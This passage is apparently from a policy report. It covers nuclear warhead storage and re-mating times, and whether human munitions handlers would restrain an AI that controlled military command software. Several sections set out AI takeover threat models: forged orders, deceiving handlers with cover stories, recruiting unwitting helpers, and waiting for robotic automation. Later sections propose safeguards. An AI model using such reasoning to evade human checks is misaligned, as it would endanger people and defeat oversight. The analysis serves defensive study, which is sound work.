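The United States has about 1,930 usable warheads in central storage. Knox estimates that some could return to service quickly but others would take years.

| Destination | Extra warheads | Estimated time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber bases | 480 | Weeks | 23 a day, if it took three weeks |
| Submarines | 950 | About six months | About five a day |
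| Silo missiles | 400 | Several years | About one every three days, if it took three to four years |

Special vehicles would bring the bomber weapons from an underground store in New Mexico, and crews would then have to load them onto aircraft. The submarines would take longer because most of the work would have to fit around their patrols. Knox attributes the delay for silo missiles to a shortage of staff and facilities.

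Her estimates for submarines and silos come from one seminar talk in 2025. The Washington Times (2025) describes another report with similar estimates of months for submarines and three to four years for silos. That report argued for adding the warheads, so exaggerating the delay would not obviously have helped its case. However, TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* says the time needed for silo missiles is unclear, and that at least some would need new parts to carry more than one warhead.

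Kristensen and colleagues give similar times for Russia. Crews could arm bombers within hours or days, but adding all the available warheads would take months for submarines and perhaps several years for land-based missiles.

The American figures are poor estimates of how fast a country could put warheads back on missiles that had none, because every American silo missile already has one warhead and crews would be adding a second and third to about half of them. A force that planned to store its warheads separately would presumably keep them closer, train more crews and design its missiles for quick fitting. China may be able to fit a warhead to a missile far faster than the American figures suggest, but it does not publish how long this takes.

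### The case for keeping warheads apart

Podvig and Serrat proposed in 2017 that Russia and the United States formally agree to keep their non-strategic warheads off their launchers. Neither country normally kept these warheads on launchers, so the agreement would mostly commit them to what they already did. It would also move the warheads farther from their launchers. Russia would put all of its non-strategic warheads in its twelve national stores. The United States would bring its bombs home from Europe or keep them at one or more European bases, in bunkers away from the airfields.

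Storing warheads far from their launchers would give leaders more time and require a deliberate decision before a nuclear weapon was ready to use. It would also protect air bases in Europe against rogue commanders and forged orders, as distant stores already protect Russia's short-range missile units.

The arrangement might also prevent a mistake by the other side. Many short-range missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a country under attack may not know which is coming. Russia has used several such missiles with conventional warheads against Ukraine. If inspectors had recently confirmed that a base had no nuclear weapons, a missile fired from it would be less likely to provoke a nuclear reply.

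Podvig and Serrat's proposed agreement would let either country suspend it in a crisis, and bring weapons out for exercises after giving notice. It would cover only non-strategic weapons, and at first only those in Europe, including Russia west of the Urals. It would not affect the 2,100 or more warheads on alert missiles.

### Are stores too easy to destroy?

Putting many warheads in a few places gives an enemy fewer targets to hit. If Russia's twelve national stores hold all 2,604 of its centrally stored warheads, they have an average of

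2,604 ÷ 12 = 217

each. An enemy who wanted to destroy 217 American silo missiles would have to hit 217 silos. One strike might not destroy a whole Russian store, since the warheads are probably spread among several bunkers, but the attacker's task is still much smaller.

Even a conventional attack can make a government fear losing its nuclear force. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda think have nuclear roles. A government that stores its warheads apart from their launchers might respond to such an attack by sending the warheads to the launchers before the enemy could strike again.

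An enemy can also destroy a missile in its silo, so mating warheads to missiles still leaves them vulnerable. Knox points out that this puts leaders under enormous time pressure to launch before an attack arrives. Countries with armed submarines at sea can take more risk with their stores, since the submarines could retaliate even if every store were lost. Pakistan has more reason to worry about its stores because, unlike the two countries in the zero-deployment proposal, it has no such submarines.

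Podvig and Serrat also address the narrower concern that moving American bombs out of their vaults in Europe would make them less secure. They note that bases in Belgium and the Netherlands had security incidents in 2010 and 2014, and that bases in the United States reportedly still use bunkers. This response is reasonable for intruders but does not address missiles.

### Would a crisis start a race to re-mate?

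If two rivals both keep their warheads in storage, each may fear that the other will arm its launchers first. Suppose one needs six hours to do this and the other needs 24. The slower country could face an armed enemy for 18 hours before its own weapons were ready, so it has a reason to start early. Its rival would then see convoys leaving the stores and might take them for preparations to attack.

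Knox describes a similar danger in adding warheads to missiles. She argues that because Russia and the United States can re-arm quickly, if one added warheads, the other would be under pressure to respond, and they could lose the chance to negotiate.

Supporters of separate storage can reply that a race lasting hours or days is safer than a decision to launch within minutes. Leaders could telephone each other while the trucks were on the road and order the warheads back into storage, but they cannot recall a missile after launch. Submarines again reduce the pressure, because a country that can already retaliate has less to lose by waiting.

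The objection still has force because either country could leave Podvig and Serrat's proposed agreement in a crisis. The agreement would therefore do little to restrain governments that already expected a war.

### Can anyone check?

Warheads are small enough to move by truck, and governments do not let foreign inspectors count the warheads in their stores. Podvig and Serrat avoid this problem by having inspectors check only places that should hold no warheads. Each country would list its central stores, which would stay closed to inspectors, and the bases where it had agreed to keep no nuclear weapons. Inspectors could visit those bases at random and look inside the bunkers. If they found a suspicious object, the host would use radiation detectors to show that it was not nuclear, a procedure that already existed under New START.

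A country could still cheat for a short time by loading an aircraft near a central store and flying it to almost any air base. Podvig and Serrat argue that warheads need protection and maintenance, so a long deployment would require facilities that inspectors or satellites should be able to find. Their argument seems right for a force hidden for months, but a surprise attack might need the weapons for only a day.

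Cruise missiles at sea are harder to check, because nuclear and conventional versions are difficult to tell apart. Podvig and Serrat suggest inspecting ships and submarines in port, though an inspection could not show what a vessel loaded afterward. Checking China's silos would be harder still, because China has never joined a treaty like New START and outsiders cannot see whether a missile in a closed silo has a warhead.

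Inspections have become less likely since the proposal appeared. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 and has shared no data on its deployed warheads since September 2022. The treaty then expired without a replacement. Podvig and Serrat's first steps would not need a new treaty. The two governments would declare that they intended to keep their warheads off their launchers, and later invite each other to visit disused storage sites. But Putin's call for constant alert suggests that Russia may be unwilling to make even the declaration.

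## Would the need for handlers stop an AI that controlled command software?

Storing warheads apart from their launchers puts people between an order and a nuclear strike. Conventional forces have such people too, in every load crew and bomb-building team. Sceptics about AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing power against people's wishes, often argue that software cannot do without human hands. Applied to munitions, the argument has four premises:

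1. Sustained violence needs physical work.
2. People do that work.
3. Enough of them would stop once they understood what was happening.
4. The AI could not replace or deceive them in time.

If all four are true, an AI that controlled only command software could not keep up its attacks for long, though it might still do great damage before the work stopped.

### How much violence would an AI need?

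Sustained violence almost certainly needs physical work, because a force whose handlers stop working can fire only what is already loaded. But whether an AI would need to sustain its violence depends on what it was trying to do.

Launching every nuclear missile that is already loaded would probably not kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes a project that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. His team concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads. An AI limited to loaded weapons would have at most 3,372 warheads on missiles, about 28 per cent of the total.

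Vermeer's team did think extinction was possible by other means, and identified four things an AI would have to do: aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and then keep operating without people to support it. The last two bear on the argument about handlers, because an AI that can persuade people to help can get its weapons loaded.

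Seizing power takes much less violence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Coups often work by making success look inevitable, so that opponents give up. The Turkish plotters dropped about 13 bombs and failed. Another hundred probably would not have saved them once much of the country had turned out against them.

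Threats need even less handling than coups do. An unfired missile stays loaded, so an AI able to launch it could make demands for weeks without any help from handlers. Handlers could not remove the threat by refusing to load more weapons. Technicians would have to unload or disable the missiles already in place, which is more dangerous than refusing to work.

### Do people still do the work?

The need for handlers would stop such an AI for now, since no armed force is known to move munitions from storage to launch without people. More AI would not change this by itself. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, an early case for worrying about AI takeover, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still win if they came to outnumber people and have more resources. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if the systems use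 computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A billion copies could plan every sortie in a war, but they could not load bombs onto aircraft by themselves.

An AI would therefore need robots, and Forethought expects armed forces to supply them. Forethought writes that "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Soldiers, officials and workers each have some of that power because they can refuse to work. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would let one person or a small group stage a coup without persuading anyone else to support it.

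Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about human plotters, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company. They also describe how somebody with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize many military robots at once, especially if the robots shared software flaws. An AI that took over command software would be in a similar position. They state that these dangers depend on AI far more capable than any that existed when their report appeared in April 2025.

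However, replacing soldiers does not in itself replace handlers. Ukraine's Droid TW 12.7 took over an infantry team's job but still needed a service crew. A ruler with an army of obedient robots could still depend completely on the people who refilled their magazines. Forethought's argument applies in full only if machines do that work too. Forethought assumes they would, since the AI it has in mind could also control robots that replace manual labourers. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

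*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how soon robots could replace people. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lee is a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", which could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Such an AI would need robots to operate mines, power stations and chip factories as well as weapons.

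Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance in the first 20 and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra believes humanoid robots are not very useful today mostly because their software is poor, and software is improving fast. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. He points to the human hand's sense of touch and to the cost of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out.

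Lee also expects companies to keep automating 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a specialised machine with a human helper is cheaper than a humanoid. Munitions handling has followed this pattern so far, for example on Britain's carriers.

An air force could automate its loading long before AI became self-sufficient, because loading is a tiny part of what a self-sufficient AI would have to do. So even if Lee is right about the 50 years, handlers may be replaced much sooner. But an AI with fully automated magazines would still need people to make bombs, fuel and electricity.

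### Would enough of them stop?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a state's dependence on its police, intelligence services and army restrains it. The government cannot harm members of these forces or their families too much, because the members could overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Forethought similarly says that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been "a crucial check on power" throughout history.

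Reluctance is not enough if a small minority can do the work. Suppose an air force has 1,000 weapons loaders and 95 per cent of them refuse. The other 50 make 16 crews of three, and if each crew arms four aircraft a day, as in the earlier F-35 example, they can arm

16 × 4 = 64 sorties a day.

The 50 who did not refuse would keep more than two squadrons flying. To stop the strikes, the 950 who refused would also have to keep those 50 away from the aircraft and the bombs.

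The calculation favors the AI because it assumes all 50 can get to the right bases. Those 50 would also need bomb builders, mechanics, fuel crews and pilots. An AI would have to keep enough people working in each of these trades, while its opponents could ground the aircraft by stopping any one trade. When machines take over a trade, the AI no longer has to persuade the people in it, and uncrewed aircraft remove the pilots, who are the most likely to know the target.

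Cotra wants researchers to track how many people an AI population depends on, which she guesses is now in the tens of millions. She argues that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would become important in takeover scenarios. Munitions handling already depends on groups that small. The squadron in the earlier example has 18 loaders, and the published figure for handlers on a British carrier is about fifty.

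People may also do the work knowing what it is for. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, points out that many historical genocides needed little technology once the killers had control. The need for human labour did not prevent those killings, because people were willing to carry them out. An AI might find it harder than a human leader to inspire the loyalty this requires, but it could give orders in a human leader's name.

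Handlers who want to refuse an order also have to believe that others will refuse. In Forethought's account, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In one of its scenarios, most military staff rely on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers undermines that expectation by hacking the adviser to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A loader who knew an order was illegal might still obey it, thinking that refusal would achieve nothing and lead to a court-martial.

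Enough handlers would probably stop work where refusal is public and spreads quickly, but this is doubtful where each crew has to decide alone. An AI that controlled command software would also control some of the channels through which crews hear about each other, though not their face-to-face conversations.

### Deceived, hired and coached helpers

Handlers whom an AI had deceived would not know they had a reason to refuse. The Minot flight and the Turkish coup attempt suggest that handlers rarely question a task that looks routine or comes with a plausible story about terrorists. So the claim that an AI could not deceive them looks weak for a single night's loading.

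It is stronger for a longer campaign, because the story has to survive every day. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each day that it collapses. The chance of its lasting 30 days is

0.9³⁰ = 4 per cent.

If the daily chance of discovery is only 1 per cent, the story has a 74 per cent chance of lasting the month. The true daily chance would depend heavily on circumstances. In peacetime the first explosions would be on the news, and ministers would deny having ordered them. During a real war, an AI that added a few targets of its own to a long list would be much more likely to go unnoticed.

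An AI might also recruit helpers from outside the armed forces. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, imagines superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone, as a step towards an economy run by robots. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but he doubts that people would put up with it. He also thinks a whole society would need tens of millions of these workers, while Cotra suggests thousands.

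Handlers provide protection partly because their skills are scarce, and coaching could reduce that protection. A good enough coach might do part of the job of the officials who supervise uncertified loaders. But an outsider coached through an earpiece would still need to get through the gate of an air base, into a locked magazine and onto a lift truck. The people who control that access would also have to be deceived or recruited, and a group of unknown civilians loading bombs onto a fighter would probably be noticed.

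Unwitting helpers are a more realistic danger. Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could have a tiny part of the population make weapons, "possibly for a bogus reason". The truck drivers Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb show that people can carry weapons across a country without knowing it. But the Observatory is explaining how an AI could get work done once it already controlled society, which gives much less reason to think that an AI could win control in the first place.

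### Waiting until machines do the handling

An AI that could not deceive handlers for long might do better to wait until armed forces no longer needed them. Some writers on takeover see the robots this would require as an obstacle. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI that wants to rule without people needs machines that can run without human help. People could see ordinary robots and factories being built and attack them before they were finished. Until then, the AI would also depend on a few data centres and an electricity supply that people could cut off.

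This is a good objection to a plan in which an AI secretly builds its own robots, but it has much less force if companies and governments build them openly for their own reasons. The essay itself allows for an exception in a world already full of robots. RAND likewise warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". RAND also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices would help if people applied them properly.

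People would have plenty of reasons to build the robots. According to Rodriguez, whoever first had an economy of robots run by superintelligence would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies and chip makers will race to let it do so. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

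Waiting has disadvantages for an AI too. The LessWrong essay notes that rival AI systems may catch up in the meantime. An AI that got into command software through a security flaw could lose its access as soon as somebody repaired the flaw, so it probably couldn't wait ten years for better loading robots. A system that armed forces trust and keep using is better placed to wait, so an AI that nobody suspects is more worrying than one that broke in.

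Forethought proposes safeguards against that sort of system. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. For munitions, this would mean running a magazine's machines on a different AI from the software that sends them orders. A single hidden fault could then not both cause a false order and make the machines carry it out.

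### How the check could disappear without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require a hostile AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems depend on people's work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing. If AI does the work instead, that dependence fades, and people's deliberate influence also weakens because they have less to bargain with.

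Machines could replace people in defence without anyone wanting that outcome. States that rely on people for defence may fall behind states that rely on machines, and officials may prefer AI because it does not "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Employers and workers who expect automation also stop investing in human skills, which makes automation more necessary when it comes.

Munitions handling would be a small part of this change, but it shows how the change could happen step by step. A navy might buy automated magazines so that it needs fewer sailors, and an army might buy a launcher that reloads itself because enemy drones kill crews. Each purchase makes sense by itself. After some years, an air force may stop training loaders because robots have done the job without trouble. Load crew chiefs who have retired by then can't easily teach the work to others.

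Governments could in principle reverse this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the formal right to switch a system off from the practical ability to do so, because an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but have no workable alternative. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep the old skills, and tested procedures for changing over. An air force, for example, might have some squadrons load by hand for a few weeks each year.

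Politics could make a reversal harder. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which drones gradually replace soldiers and then the people who command them. Leaders program their "red lines" into the drones to look tough in negotiations, and later find that removing those red lines looks weak. The scenario is imagined, so it illustrates how this might happen but not how likely it is.

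*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also predicts that competition will push armed forces towards replacing human operators. It suggests that each country might gain by insisting that its enemies keep people in control, and raises the question of whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the kind of disobedience that people are capable of. Forethought thinks autonomous military systems should sometimes refuse orders even when a leader insists that the orders are legal, though it expects many people to be reluctant to trust machines with that judgement.

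A loading robot that could refuse orders would need information about the target, as a human loader would. Armed forces could provide that information, and the robot could check every order without tiring. But the information might come from the same network that the hostile AI controlled.

Gradual automation leaves more time to respond than a sudden takeover. The changes appear in budgets and contracts years before the machines arrive, and a parliament that wanted to keep human loaders could pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to coordinate a response even if they noticed the change. That may be too pessimistic for armed forces, which already keep some expensive human procedures around nuclear weapons because they fear what could happen without them.

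### A salvo, a month and several years

How much the need for handlers would restrain an AI depends most on how long the AI has to keep up its strikes. The cases below all assume that the AI can issue convincing orders and that the people who fire weapons obey them. The month-long case uses the squadron of 24 F-35s described earlier, with every aircraft loaded at the start and six load crews who can arm 24 sorties a day.

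| Case | Other assumptions | Work the AI needs from handlers | Do handlers matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single salvo | The AI uses only loaded weapons and finishes within hours | None | Hardly at all |
| A month-long campaign | Handling is no more automated than today | Arming 720 sorties after the first 24 | Yes, a great deal |
| Control held for years | The AI directs a government, and robots improve | A lot at first, then less | Yes at first, then less and less |

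Handlers can at most keep stored weapons, such as Pakistan's warheads, out of a salvo. If the launch crews refused the order to fire, the salvo could fail without any handler knowing about the order.

In the month-long campaign, the squadron could fly

24 + (24 × 30) = 744 sorties

if everyone kept working. If all the load crews discovered the deception and stopped at the end of day three, the total would be 96, a cut of 87 per cent. If only half of them stopped then, it would be

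96 + (12 × 27) = 420 sorties.

If all the crews instead worked through day 15 and then stopped, the total would be 384. Complete refusal halfway through the month would therefore reduce the total slightly more than refusal by half the crews on the third day would. Handlers have the most effect when they act together, and an early warning that reaches only some of them is less useful than it seems.

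Limited stocks, repairs and enemy action would lower all of these totals, and the AI might hit its best targets in the first few days. Even so, a month gives political leaders time to find out what is happening, close the bases and switch off the network. A false campaign that needs hundreds of people's work every day is much more vulnerable to such intervention than a salvo is.

The hardest case to judge is an AI that keeps control for years. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human dictators have done this on a smaller scale, some for decades. They needed soldiers and handlers the whole time, but they could reward the loyal, watch the rest and punish anyone who organised against them. An AI that directed a government could do the same, probably with better surveillance.

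Handlers would then be a few of the many millions of workers the AI depended on, and not the hardest to replace. Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI in control would be in no hurry, so it could keep people at work until robots were ready. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree partly about how long people would keep some power over the AI, which might be ten years or 50. During that time, a general strike that shut down power stations and chip factories could threaten it. If only munitions handlers stopped work, the AI would be disarmed just until new ones were trained.

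## Do any rules require people in the loading chain?

Some rules require people in the loading chain, but the armed services can change most of them without outside approval. The U.S. Air Force's manuals set the size of a load crew and require its members to be certified, because an untrained crew might drop a bomb or fit it badly. American policy on autonomous weapons, where one would expect such a rule, does not require that people, rather than machines, load the munitions that software orders.

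### Directive 3000.09

The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

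The directive does not mention loading or custody, only "logistics support", which the services have to develop along with training and doctrine. It excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably would not cover a driverless truck that took missile pods to a launcher, or machines on an American ship like the moles that carry pallets inside Britain's carriers.

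A robot built into a launcher is a harder case because the department's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system. The robot might therefore have to meet the directive's standards for cybersecurity and protection against tampering. Those standards would help against an intruder, but they would not require a person at the launcher. A launcher that reloaded itself would not need the senior officials' approval as long as an operator chose the targets.

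Other governments express much the same concern in different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British policy of "context-appropriate human involvement" and a 2025 statement by 42 states in favour of "meaningful human control". Either phrase could cover loading, but both come from a debate about who chooses the targets.

### A policy under revision

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new version seems to have become public by early December.

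The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, and an official could easily regard a human loading step as one of them. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but they could do that from a screen.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain, which links finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If it did, the directive's security standards might extend to the software used to tell a base which bombs to build. That would make a forged work order less likely, but it would not require the base to keep the people who might question one.

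Congress may put some of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, under which operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. Liang lists no requirement about loading. The draft would also have the Pentagon record near misses and study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", which could include loaders' skills. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary from November, still cites the act by its Senate bill number, so the act had probably not become law by then.

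ARI, an American AI policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. A crew may spend 50 minutes loading an F-16, which is 600 times as long. No law protects that delay, because nobody created it as a safeguard. Even if one did, the crew would not know the target.

A written rule might not be enough. A congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

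### Armed ships with nobody aboard

Congress was once wary of putting missiles on large uncrewed ships. It paid for two of the ships in the 2020 budget but barred the Navy from spending that money on vertical launch cells. The Navy's early plans allowed for a few sailors aboard at times, mainly while it worked out how to operate them.

Neither position is a lasting rule. The limit on launch cells applied to one year's funding, and the Navy fired a missile from Ranger in 2021. It has since turned to smaller vessels that carry their weapons and sensors in containers. No law in force in 2026 appears to require people aboard an armed uncrewed ship. The Senate's draft spending bill for 2027 provides $1.9 billion for several new kinds of munition, including cheap ones that come in containers.

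Directive 3000.09 applies to these ships but allows the operator to be elsewhere. If a person ashore picks each target, a ship carrying Tomahawks counts as semi-autonomous and needs no special approval. The directive also waives that approval for supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel against objects such as incoming missiles. The handlers who loaded the ship in port would be the last people to touch its weapons, perhaps weeks before anyone fired them.

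### AI and nuclear command

Nuclear weapons have stricter rules, but these also concentrate on the decision to fire. Under a policy statement in the American defence act for 2025, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on messages from command authorities and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The part about messages comes closest to covering custody, since custodians rely on those messages, but the statement does not require the custodian to be a person.

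The Biden administration had a broader rule, in guidance under National Security Memorandum 25, that agencies should not use AI to remove people from actions critical to carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Handing over a warhead is arguably such an action. The memorandum's replacement, NSPM-11, rescinded both the memorandum and its guidance. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though its promised classified annex may.

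The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A machine that brought a warhead out of a bunker would not be making that decision. The two-person rule governs who may be near a warhead, but it does not clearly require anyone to be there if a machine works alone.

International statements also stop short of requiring people in the loading chain. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The resolution calls for human control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Podvig and Serrat's zero-deployment proposal would do more for custody because it concerns where the warheads are, but no government has adopted it.

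All these rules govern how states use AI. They could stop a defence ministry from buying a dangerous system, but in practice they would not constrain an AI that was already forging orders. Locked munitions stores and the lack of a loading machine would still hinder it.

### Why safety rules favour machines

American explosives-safety rules favour automation because their main principle is to expose the fewest people to the smallest amount of explosive for the shortest time. In 1967 a rocket fired by accident on the flight deck of the carrier USS Forrestal, and the fire and exploding bombs killed 134 people. The moles on a British carrier are a clear improvement under the American principle if they really cut the number of handlers from 150 to fifty.

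Staff shortages are another reason to use machines. The U.S. Air Force fought Iran after years of cuts to its support staff. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for uncrewed forces should reach its first working capability by October 2027, and that the services were to receive directions on robotics career fields in December 2026. If total troop numbers stay the same, some robotics technicians may come from older trades such as loading.

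Loading munitions with fewer people usually reduces accidents, and a safety officer can count the injuries that a machine prevents. There is no way to count any false strikes that handlers may have deterred. An office that judges loading equipment by accidents and cost will therefore nearly always prefer fewer people.

The principle allows only the fewest people the operation needs, but this leaves some room for a human check, because a government could decide that the operation includes somebody confirming the order. The government would have to put that in writing, or reviewers would probably remove the person in the next efficiency review.

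### Keeping some munitions apart from their launchers

One way to keep a human step is to leave some launchers empty in peacetime. Unlike the other two designs below, this can limit the first salvo, because it lowers L, the number of loaded weapons.

Storing munitions apart from their launchers reduces readiness much more for some weapons than for others. An Archer howitzer takes five minutes to fill from its support vehicle, so an army loses very little readiness by keeping the magazine empty until a crisis. Armies already store most rocket pods away from their trucks. A destroyer a week's sail from a pier would need about two weeks to fetch its Tomahawks and return. Air-defence missiles are poorly suited to separate storage anywhere.

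A sensible version might keep Tomahawks off ships in their home ports and load them before each deployment. The navy would need more storage ashore and more crane time at each port. Handlers would face more danger, because each extra loading or unloading means lifting live missiles over a deck. An enemy could also destroy the stored missiles.

Separation is at least fairly easy to check, because an auditor can look into a launch cell and see whether it is empty. Auditors have no way yet to be sure that a command system will never forge an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance.

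### Confirming work orders by another route

A base could also refuse to release live munitions until a second message confirmed the work order. The message would have to come through a channel the command software could not write to, such as a separate telephone line to an officer who had seen the original tasking. The code words that the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians checked from 1960 worked similarly.

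This need not slow anything down much. If a confirmation took ten minutes and the squadron of 24 F-35s needed one for each of its 24 daily sorties, the officer would spend

24 × 10 = 240 minutes

a day on them, or four hours. Crews could build the bombs in the meantime and hold them on the trailer until the call came. The extra danger is that loaded trailers would stand around a little longer.

Most of the money would go on people. Keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes about five people, so 100 bases would need about 500. They would also need their own communications, but the trend is towards shared ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy that includes connecting nuclear command and communications to the network being built for the other forces.

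It is hard to decide what the base should do when the second line fails. If it releases the bombs anyway, an intruder only has to cut the line, but if it holds them, an enemy can stop the strikes the same way. A government could choose to hold the bombs in peacetime and release them during a declared war, but the check would then be off in wartime, when a false order is easiest to hide.

Confirming that an order is genuine also doesn't stop a general who is staging a coup, because the general's orders are genuine. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests requiring more than one party to authorise the use of autonomous weapons. At a magazine, that could mean that the official who confirms an order belongs to a different chain of command from the person who issued it. The general would then need an accomplice in another organisation.

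### Leaving a gap that machines cannot cross

On British carriers, people already transfer munitions where the moles' tracks end, between the magazine and the aircraft. A navy could require such a gap in its designs, so that no machine that takes munitions out of a magazine could also put them on a launcher.

A loading step that a person must do by hand is harder to defeat than an approval button, because the bomb stops moving when the loader stops pushing the trolley. ARI argues that people who supervise fast machines tend to approve actions without checking them, because they trust the system and have little time. An operator who approves 200 pallet movements a day on a screen may well stop reading them, and an intruder might be able to press the button without the operator.

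The readiness cost is that people's speed sets the rate of fire again. With a manual transfer from its resupply vehicle, the uncrewed launcher in the earlier example could fire six rockets before it needed a person, instead of 30. The people also cost money. If each of the fifty handlers on a British carrier cost £60,000 a year, which is an assumption, a navy that kept them would forgo a saving of

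50 × £60,000 = £3 million a year

per ship. By comparison, spares and support for the moles should cost about £2 million a year.

The strongest objection to requiring manual transfer is that it deliberately puts people beside live munitions and, near the front, within reach of enemy drones. Ukraine uses robots to carry ammunition because the soldiers carrying it were being killed. A general rule against automatic transfer would be hard to defend there, and an army would probably ignore it. The rule makes far more sense at air bases and in ships' magazines, where the munitions are larger and the handlers are usually safer.

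### Limits, records and witnesses

Forethought worries mainly that leaders will use AI to avoid relying on people who might refuse their orders. It cites South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. It also notes that the American rules on autonomous weapons exist only in a directive, which the Pentagon could rescind at any time. It sees the annual defence bill as a realistic way to get firmer rules.

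Several of its ideas would suit munitions well. A limit on how much autonomous force one person can command would mean little unless it counted loaded weapons, because a commander with 1,000 drones and ten warheads is much less dangerous than one with 100 of each. Full records of government AI use, with automatic alerts to an outside body, could include every release of live munitions from storage. An auditor could then ask why a base drew 120 bombs on a quiet day, even without knowing the targets. The officers who revealed the Minot flight went to a newspaper, and better protection for whistleblowers would give handlers a lawful way to report something odd to Congress.

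These measures would barely reduce readiness and would not put anyone nearer to a bomb. They are also slow, so records and complaints might expose a campaign that lasted weeks but would be no use against a salvo. An AI that controlled the database might also alter the records unless another organisation kept a copy.

Forethought considers it a real disadvantage that rules may slow the adoption of AI, so it prefers safeguards that reduce military capability only slightly. By that standard, confirming work orders seems the best of the three designs for air bases, and empty magazines seem best for artillery. Manual transfer is worthwhile mainly where people still do the work.

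It would be easier to decide soon whether to require people in the loading chain. ARI warns that once the armed forces have a system in service, the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed, and that programmes acquire supporters who resist changes. Most automatic loaders for missiles and aircraft are still prototypes. The U.S. Army's contract for a launcher that may one day reload itself runs until about mid-2029, and until then the engineers could still include a step for a person.
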